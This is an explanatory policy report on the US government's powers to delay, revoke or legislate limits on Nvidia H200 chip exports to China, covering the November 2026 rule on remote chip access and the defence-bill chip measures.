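**Delay.** Officials can stop approving applications. They can also return an application without a decision if it has gaps they cannot resolve with the applicant, and a new application restarts the 90-day clock. In the Act, Congress gave its opinion that decisions should generally take 30 days, but did not require it.

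The pace of approval depends on who is in charge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A successor could press them to slow down. In 2025 the government promised Nvidia H20 licences in mid-July but began issuing them only in August, around the time that Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of its revenue. The delay may have had several causes, but it shows that a promise of licences does not guarantee their prompt issue.

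Delay does not affect licences already issued. However, the January rule gives BIS an unusual power to disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Every shipment needs a laboratory's certificate, so BIS could use this power to hold up approved sales until the seller found another laboratory.

BIS can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for a product, without publishing anything. It did this with the A100 and H100 in August 2022, about six weeks before the first general controls, and again with the H20 in April 2025. This method is fast, but it would not stop H200 sales, because the H200 already requires a licence. It would be more useful against a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to avoid the licence requirement.

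**Suspension and revocation.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change, suspend or revoke any licence "without notice" under its regulations. It can also stop a shipment at any stage and order the return of goods already in transit. It can take any of these steps even if the company has done nothing wrong. According to a 2011 BIS rule, *Export Administration Regulations*, the agency can also revoke a licence to serve a foreign policy interest.

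In May 2024 BIS revoked licences that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei. A year later it suspended licences to ship American jet engines to COMAC, a Chinese aircraft maker, then restored them about five weeks later as trade talks improved. The COMAC case is probably the better guide to H200 sales under Trump, because officials used the licences as a bargaining tool.

A suspension might even apply to the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If those chips are still on their way to the buyers named in their licences, BIS could order the seller to return them. The agency would have to rely on Nvidia and its distributors to comply, since American officials cannot seize chips in Hong Kong.

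The executive branch can also undo the January rule by issuing a new one. Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and wait before the final version takes effect, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from these steps. The president only has to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance, with no minimum notice period. BIS filed the January rule for publication on the afternoon of 13 January, and it took effect on 15 January. The November rule on renting chips abroad took effect three days after BIS issued it. Drafting a rule and getting other departments to agree still takes longer than sending a letter, so this method comes last.

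BIS could also use a rule to target individual buyers. Sales to companies on the Entity List do not qualify for case-by-case review, so adding Alibaba to the list would cut off its access without affecting Tencent's.

Only the last method can produce a formal reversal as defined here. If BIS revoked every H200 licence and ignored every new application, the January rule would still be in force and the outcome would be de facto closure. A rule that restored the presumption of denial would count as a formal reversal even if large deliveries followed it. It would apply to new applications, but existing licences would remain valid until BIS revoked them or they expired. Based on Nvidia's estimated deliveries to the end of October, buyers may still be entitled to more than 700,000 of the chips approved by May.

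### What a company can do

When BIS plans to refuse a licence application, it gives the company a written explanation and 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the written explanation unless BIS reverses its decision. The company then has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, currently Kessler. A company that loses an existing licence can also appeal to the under secretary.

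The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets the under secretary refuse a hearing on an appeal and requires only that he decide it "within a reasonable time". The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it, and his ruling is final. Companies cannot use this procedure to challenge a new rule.

Courts also offer companies little protection. The law that frees BIS from public comment also exempts its export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal authority, but a judge would be reluctant to overrule the president on national security. If the case involved classified evidence, the government could show it to the judge but not the company. Lobbying had a better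 chance of success than a lawsuit in 2025, when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge over the H20 and waited for the policy to change.

### What might hold officials back

The tariff gives the government a small reason to keep sales going. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* quotes an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the tariff would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13 percent of US tax revenue. Raising that much would take $26 billion of sales, about eleven times what Nvidia sold in its best quarter under the policy. Nvidia is no longer shipping, so the tariff revenue from its chips has stopped.

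Money that companies have already committed is no stronger a restraint on the executive branch, because the companies bear the loss. The April 2025 ban went ahead even though Nvidia stood to take a charge on its H20 chips. Chinese buyers with unfilled orders have no say in US policy, although Beijing could retaliate on their behalf.

Lobbying mattered a great deal while Jensen Huang led Nvidia. His resignation removed the most effective advocate for the sales and made his government contacts a liability. Critics are asking whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang weakened oversight of Nvidia's sales, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. AMD can still lobby, but it has never had as much influence over this policy.

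The people now in office are probably the strongest restraint. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Commerce Secretary Lutnick stalled action to curb the sales even though Trump had approved it three times. BIS issued its rule on renting chips five days after the report, so that may have been the measure he was delaying. Either way, the report suggests that Trump is less attached to open sales than Lutnick is. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

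This kind of protection can disappear quickly. Trump could dismiss Lutnick, Bessent or Kessler at any time, or overrule them to gain something from Beijing. Even if he does neither, the next president will inherit the same powers on 20 January 2029 and will probably appoint other people to use them.

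## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November 2026 the administration issued another rule, this time to tighten control of remote access to chips. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, did not change H200 licensing. It could still affect H200 sales, because many of the chips that Washington licensed for Chinese companies cannot enter mainland China.

### How Chinese companies use chips abroad

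A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips abroad by sending its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and downloading the trained parameters. Until November 2026, renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could buy. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licences for selling Blackwell-class chips to China, but no general export rule stopped foreign data centres from renting those chips to Chinese companies.

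Chinese companies have rented chips abroad for several years. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties (CSIS, *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*). One large supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Its former head, Alice Huang, reportedly helped broker $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). That is five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter under the H200 policy, though not all of those chips necessarily served Chinese customers. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which was already illegal.

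Direct sales came to depend on remote access too. In August 2026 Beijing let in a limited number of H200s under its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent were each licensed by the US to buy up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The 100,000 figure may be rough, since BIS's records show 150,000 approved for Tencent. Those chips could go to Hong Kong or a third country, and engineers on the mainland would have to use them remotely.

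### Which data centres need a licence

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule controls the movement and use of the chips, not the rental service.

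Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so ByteDance's subsidiaries in Singapore would count as Chinese customers. It applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it.

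"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of the chips available to such customers. In H200s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The number is smaller for more powerful chips, about 570 of AMD's MI325X or 330 of Nvidia's B200. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would take more than 12 years to train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. The threshold therefore allows research and small models but not a large training run.

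The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid it just by spreading chips across several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Fifty sites with 750 H200s each would have nearly enough chips for a 90-day run of the example model, but training on all of them together would require linking them, and they would then count as one. Running finished models is easier to divide because separate sites can serve different users, so the rule may restrict training more than everyday use.

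The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and then rents more than the threshold amount to Tencent, it needs a licence at that point. This applies even if another company built the chips into a foreign-made server. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this control has no such exemption.

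The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users of a social media app. This exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance. Chips used for these systems can also train language models, so BIS will depend on operators to find out what their customers are doing and report it honestly.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The ordinary review can take 90 days if departments disagree, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time.

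BIS will review these applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. As written, section 744.24 is therefore more lenient about renting Blackwell-class chips than the existing rules are about buying them, but it is unknown how many applications BIS will approve.

The rule seems to let Chinese companies keep renting chips in American data centres, because chips that never leave the United States are not exports. A bill in Congress would clarify that US export controls cover some foreign use of those chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

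### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has any Chinese customers. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to China or another restricted country.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft wanted to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

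The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against governments that tolerate evasion. Officials can therefore close much more of the rental market without writing another 132-page rule.

The same document formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to remove it from the regulations.

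### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

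The Treasury and the White House appear to have lost patience with the Commerce Department. The week before BIS released the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On the day of the release, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. Trump added that he understood both sides. That evening Commerce defended its record in a joint statement with the Justice Department, which noted that it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

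BIS's staff may still have helped draft the rule. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing the rule and that it could help the department answer critics. The published document also lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions. The press release may be better evidence of who wanted credit or wanted to avoid blame than of who wrote the text.

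Lutnick's support now seems to protect H200 sales less than it did. If the Treasury and the National Security Council can direct a BIS rule on rentals, they could also direct one on sales. But Bessent defended the existing limits on 20 November, which suggests that he does not want a new rule on sales.

### Objections from industry

The sharpest dispute is over the past legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about this in the rule "contestable". Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley concludes that export controls did not bar them from providing remote access before November.

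BIS could answer that those opinions concerned the computing service, while the export of advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China already required a licence. Some operators may have needed a licence all along if "for" covers chips that a Singapore company buys to serve one Chinese tenant, but not if it covers only chips that the tenant itself receives.

Whether past rentals were legal affects future Chinese access as well as possible penalties. To keep a large Chinese customer, an operator must now describe to BIS a service that BIS may think was illegal. Some operators will probably drop the customer instead, which would reduce Chinese access even if BIS approved every application it received.

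Morrison Foerster also says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Operators with several sites may have to separate the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, and every operator must look into its customers' direct and indirect owners. The five-country requirement could revive complaints from industry and US allies, who protested against the much wider licensing in the AI Diffusion Rule.

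Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027. This interim final rule applies in the meantime, so operators have to prepare licence applications before they know whether BIS will change the terms. BIS may not soften the rule in response. The chip controls of October 2022 also began as an interim final rule, and BIS widened them a year later.

### Whether a reversal has begun

The rule's stated purpose gives some support to the view that US policy has turned back toward tighter controls. BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, but H200 sales add to that ability. An official who took this purpose seriously would find the January rule hard to defend. The law firm Morrison Foerster also sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls since 2022, despite interruptions. The H200 policy may be another interruption.

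The contents of the rule suggest the opposite. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, including all three that the January rule amended, so its drafters could have restored the presumption of denial for H200s, but they did not. That omission and Bessent's remark are better evidence of the administration's intentions than a general statement of purpose.

The scandal around Jensen Huang could also explain why the rule came out when it did, and more simply than a change of mind about H200s. Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, which rented out chips rather than buying H200s under Chinese licences. The scandal cannot explain the whole rule, because Commerce had been preparing it for some time.

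The two policies can support each other. A licensed H200 sale gives the US government tariff revenue, a test result and the buyer's name. When a Malaysian company rents out the same chip, the US government may get none of these. The January rule, as published in the Federal Register, already required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An administration that wanted licensed sales to continue would have good reason to stop Chinese customers from renting the chips abroad instead.

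That logic works only if Chinese companies can bring the chips into mainland China. If Beijing keeps most of ByteDance's allowance outside the mainland, ByteDance cannot simply replace rented chips with imported ones. Its allowance of up to 100,000 H200s is about 130 times the new threshold, so an outside operator could not host much of it without a licence. Putting the chips in a data centre that ByteDance owned abroad would also require a licence, because US rules already required one for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China.

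The view that the administration sees rentals and sales as separate matters is therefore more convincing, but restricting rentals still affects sales. The rule should raise a forecaster's estimate of formal reversal only slightly. It should raise the estimate of de facto closure by more, because it makes licensed chips harder to use in the places where Beijing allows them. This is true even without counting Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the next day.

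BIS's decisions on the first applications are due around February 2027. If it refuses to let foreign data centres serve Chinese companies but keeps licensing H200s for delivery to China, the two policies are probably separate. If it stops approving either, officials may have begun to block H200 exports to China by delaying licences.

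## Bills in Congress to write the limits into law

BIS can replace its January rule within days, but it cannot waive an act of Congress. Congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip measures into this year's defence bill, which would bind both Trump and his successor if enacted. Supporters say the measures would ban sales to China of chips more powerful than the H200 and allow H200 sales under licence, subject to review by Congress. Earlier drafts would also have stopped H200 sales for a time, so the final wording could still affect whether those sales continue.

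### How a bill becomes binding

A bill on export controls normally starts in the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber may vote on it. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must usually agree to end debate first, so a large minority can stop most bills. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

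Few bills get through all of this alone, so members try to attach them to the NDAA. The act sets policy and authorises spending for most US defence activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Trump would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop a chip measure in it. He vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

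Measures to write the limits into law are most vulnerable when the House and Senate negotiate. A small group of leaders settles the final text and can drop a measure that one chamber has already passed.

The GAIN AI Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. In 2025 the Senate included it in a defence bill that passed by 77 votes to 20 (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025). The White House and Nvidia then lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final act (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, ten days after he announced the H200 sales.

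The January rule's conditions on American orders and factory capacity serve much the same purpose as Banks's GAIN AI bill, and Banks says the rule took its core principles from it. But BIS can drop those conditions at any time, which it could not have done had the bill become law.

### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most important of this year's measures for the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, a week after BIS released its rule. Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. The sponsors changed the Act again before it entered the defence bill negotiations.

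The April text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), divides data centre chips into two groups. BIS could license "covered" chips for China after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse every application for "restricted" chips. The table applies the April thresholds to the chips discussed so far and to one hypothetical new chip.

| Chip | Group | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Covered | Memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second (threshold 1,400) |
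| Nvidia H200 | Covered | TPP of about 15,800 (threshold 4,800) |
| AMD MI325X | Covered | TPP of about 20,900 (threshold 4,800) |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | Restricted | TPP of about 36,000 (threshold 21,000) |
| New chip with a TPP of 15,000, launched in 2027 | Restricted | First marketed after 1 January 2026, with a TPP above 4,800 |

The bill also restricts chips with a performance density of 21 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H200's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4, slightly below the limit.

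The last row of the table, on new chips designed to fit under the limits, could matter most by 2030. BIS's January rule leaves it unclear whether such chips would qualify. The April bill would ban them, so Nvidia could not design another chip to fit under the limits, as it did with the H20. Chinese companies could still apply for H200s, but by the end of 2030 every chip of that power available to them would be at least five years old.

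### How long the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last

The April bill sets no end date for the ban, but it fixes the thresholds only until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. After that, BIS could make a change to the thresholds if an interagency committee approved it by majority vote, the commerce secretary consulted Congress and updated the strategy, and the change did not harm national security.

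In July the sponsors cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. If Trump signed the bill in mid-December 2026 and the ban started then, a two-year ban would end about five weeks before he leaves office. An 18-month ban would end in June 2028, leaving him seven months to approve Blackwell sales.

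If the 18-month period still starts only when the strategy is delivered, a late strategy would make the period end later. It is also unclear whether the ban would expire automatically after 18 months or BIS would only gain the power to loosen it. Faisal's phrase "at least 18 months" fits either reading.

### What H200 sellers and buyers would face

Under the April bill, BIS would have to send the two committees each H200 application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving the application. The period would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, which covers the summer recess. BIS's own review can take 90 days if departments disagree, so a contested licence could take four months, or five in summer. The bill would also bar BIS from issuing a general licence covering many sales at once.

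The certifications in the April bill are a bigger obstacle than the wait. BIS would have to certify that the US government has no information that the buyer supports, "directly or indirectly", China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. An honest official probably could not sign that statement for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with military ties. These four companies account for 272,000, or 31 percent, of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May.

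BIS would also have to certify that the sale does not harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power. Read literally, this requirement rules out every sale, since each H200 that reaches China narrows the lead slightly. An administration that wanted to sell could decide that only large effects count. A court would probably not stop it, because the bill puts the new section in the part of the Export Control Reform Act that already exempts BIS from most legal challenges.

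The July version seems milder. Banks's summary, published by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists different certifications. Sales must not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, violate existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. These conditions are close to those in the January rule. BIS does not treat the Pentagon's list as a bar under existing controls, so sales to Alibaba could qualify. If Banks's summary is complete, the sponsors have removed the condition most likely to block the largest buyers.

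None of the versions requires BIS to approve anything. The bill would codify only the limits in the H200 rule, though Banks describes it as codifying the rule's controls. A future president could still restore a presumption of denial for the H200 with a new BIS rule.

### Existing licences and the freeze on new ones

Two other clauses of the April bill would interrupt H200 sales as soon as it became law. One cancels every existing licence to sell covered chips to China. Buyers may still be entitled to more than 700,000 approved chips, and they would lose that entitlement. The other requires a licence for transfers within China, which the bill defines to include Hong Kong. If Nvidia's distributors still own the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they would need new licences to deliver them to mainland buyers, even if Beijing let the chips in.

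The other clause orders BIS to refuse all new applications, within one business day of receiving them, until 14 days after Commerce submits its strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasted. Officials could write the strategy in a few weeks if they wanted sales to resume, or keep working on it until the end of the president's term if they did not, citing the law as the reason for every refusal.

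A law that requires BIS to refuse every H200 application is a formal reversal as defined here, even if it lasts only a month. The main open question about the H200 is therefore whether the bill still contains these two clauses. The House committee's January version had both. Neither Banks's July summary nor Faisal's account of the December deal mentions either one.

| Provision | House committee, January | Senate bill, April | Senate package, July | Deal reported in December |
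|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class sales | Banned | Banned | Banned for 18 months | Banned for at least 18 months |
| H200-level sales | Licensable after notice | Licensable after notice | Licensable after certification | Licensable, with 30 days for Congress to block |
| Procedure for a blocking resolution | Yes | No | Not mentioned | Not described |
| Existing H200-level licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
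| Freeze on new licences | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both clauses may still be in the bill even though the press summary omits them. Banks had reason to leave them out, because he was presenting the bill as support for Trump's policy, and cancelling licences that Trump's own officials had issued would not fit that description. But the sponsors softened other parts of the bill between April and July, and dropping the freeze on H200 sales would be an obvious concession to win the White House's acceptance. It seems somewhat more likely than not that both clauses have been removed or weakened.

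The December deal, as reported, would still let the US government license H200 sales, subject to congressional review, though sales might be interrupted at first.

### Whether Congress could block a licence

Under the House version, Congress could block an H200 licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Trump would presumably veto one against a sale that his own administration had proposed, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to block the sale.

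The drafters could not have avoided the veto by renaming the procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote that never reaches the president. The drafters could instead have banned each sale unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, which would have required the sale's supporters to win the vote. None of the versions described here does that for the H200.

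FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backs the bill, compares the bill's procedure to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That procedure let the two chambers block a sale without the president's agreement until 1986, when Congress rewrote it to comply with the 1983 ruling.

Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales and that none has blocked a sale. This is mainly because most never came close to passing. Two of the closest attempts concerned Saudi Arabia. In 1986 both chambers voted against a missile sale, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate again failed to override.

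Support for chip controls is unusually broad. In the House committee, 42 of 45 members voted for the AI OVERWATCH Act, far more than two-thirds. But a Republican takes much less political risk by voting for a general right of review than by voting to overturn a particular decision by a Republican president. Two-thirds majorities against individual H200 licences therefore look very unlikely while Trump is in office. They would be easier to get under a president whose own party disliked the sales, but that president could refuse the licences directly.

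Congressional review can still change what the executive branch proposes. Before the 1986 vote, Reagan removed portable Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win support. The State Department also normally shows proposed arms sales to the relevant committees 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a senior member objects, the department generally holds the sale until the two agree. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, considers this informal stage more important than the formal one.

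He doubts that it would work as well for chips, because it depends on goodwill and the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with formal notices for $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee member's hold. BIS could do the same with H200s, leaving Congress with a resolution that Trump could veto.

A more dependable effect is that Congress would learn about each licence in advance. Mast released licence records in November, six months after the last approval they covered. Under the April bill, the committees would receive the buyer's name, the number of chips and the conditions before BIS approved the sale. A company on the Pentagon's list would face hearings and news stories before it received any chips. That could discourage some applications, particularly from Nvidia, which is already under scrutiny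 for its sales to China.

### Renting chips abroad

The December deal also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centres, a provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The April bill dealt with this only in part. It would require a licence for chips sold to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips go, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would need one to buy them. But it would not stop the subsidiary from renting chips owned by a Malaysian company.

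BIS's November rule already restricts such rentals, but a clearly worded law would settle much of the dispute, going forward, over the agency's earlier opinions on remote computing. It would also prevent a later administration from withdrawing the restriction on its own.

One part of the April bill would loosen controls by letting American cloud companies ship advanced chips to their own data centres in most countries without the usual licences. The companies would have to meet security and ownership standards and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The exemption lists two sections of the export regulations but not the section on Chinese remote customers, which BIS wrote seven months later. Unless the negotiators have updated the list, an exempt company would still need BIS's permission to rent large numbers of chips to ByteDance.

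### Chip tracking and chipmaking machines

The other two measures in the deal would affect H200 sales less directly. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Some critics doubt that BIS can check where H200s end up, so better tracking could make the sales easier to defend in Washington.

The act could make the chips harder to sell in China. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed similar legislation, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features and "backdoors" in the H20. If American law required chips to report their location, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to keep them out. On balance, the act therefore probably makes a formal reversal slightly less likely and de facto closure more likely.

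The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to bring in matching controls. Negotiators softened the servicing restrictions. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft banned outright.

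If the act worked, Chinese factories would produce fewer AI chips, and H200s would be worth more to Chinese buyers. Beijing might then allow more H200 imports. It might also retaliate against a new restriction, and the Chinese embassy has objected to all three bills. In July the embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

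### The SAFE CHIPS Act

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act, on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have had to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. The best Nvidia chip China could buy at the time was the H20. After the 30 months, Commerce would have had to brief Congress a month before any loosening took effect.

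Such a freeze would be a clear formal reversal of current policy, because it would again block China from buying the H200. A 30-month freeze starting in mid-December 2026 would last until June 2029, so it would also bind the next president for about five months.

The SAFE CHIPS Act is not part of the December deal, and Ricketts himself co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in April. He seems to have based that choice on what could pass, since a bill that accepted Trump's decision on the H200 and his refusal on Blackwell let Republicans vote for chip controls without voting against the president.

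### Supporters and opponents

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists among the bill's supporters FDD Action, the conservative think tank American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Some AI developers also favour tight controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls it supports on security grounds also serve its commercial interest, as Khawam notes of AI companies in general.

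Some supporters of export controls think the bill is too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that no set of conditions can make AI chip sales to China safe and enforceable, and that the United States should ban them all. Warren backs the three measures and summed up part of their message as "Don't send chips to China", but the reported deal would let licensed H200 shipments to China continue.

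Khawam takes nearly the opposite view. He would extend notice and review to the most powerful chips as well, because a ban written for one year's conditions can stay in force long after they change. This concern has some merit. Repealing a law requires both chambers and usually the president, so a ban with little active support can survive because opponents lack the votes to remove it. A statutory ban would therefore be much less likely to be reversed by 2030 than anything BIS has done since April 2025.

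Opposition was loudest in January. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, shared a post calling the bill an attack on the president's authority and commented "Correct". Over two days, about a dozen conservative influencers criticised the bill in very similar words, and two of their posts contained the same typing error, a lower-case L in place of the I in "AI". The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not establish who paid for the campaign. Brian Mast, the bill's House sponsor, blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

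The technology industry still opposed all three bills in July. In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, used *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) to call for a defence bill without them, to avoid harming the chip industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, seems to have had other priorities. Its October *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged the House and Senate to agree on a final bill, and its first two objections concerned limits on share buybacks and the government's rights to contractors' technical data.

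Nvidia's position has shifted the most. It lobbied against GAIN AI in 2025, and Jensen Huang publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. At a televised Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, then asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

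Nvidia has also voluntarily begun to do some of what the Chip Security Act would require. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for US government audits.

Self-interest explains Nvidia's change of position better than conviction does. Nvidia already cannot sell Blackwell chips to China and has stopped selling H200s there, so the bill would take away little current revenue. The company could lose future sales if new chips stay banned and China would have bought them. But with senators asking about smuggling, Nvidia had good reason to stop fighting over sales it might never make.

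### The defence bill in early December

Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) announced on 14 July that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's defence bill, the NDAA. It was actually in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that Senate leaders planned to add to the bill during debate. A motion to begin that debate failed the same day, with 50 votes for and 46 against when 60 were required, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the cost of the bill, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have.

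In mid-October the Senate still had only a committee version of its bill, as Cooper and Burke noted. The AI OVERWATCH Act was formally in a weaker position than GAIN AI, which had passed the full Senate by that point a year earlier.

Its political position was better. House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures, and Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Scott's committee oversees export controls in the Senate, so his refusal could have kept the measures out. Political Wire, quoting Politico, called his support "a significant endorsement".

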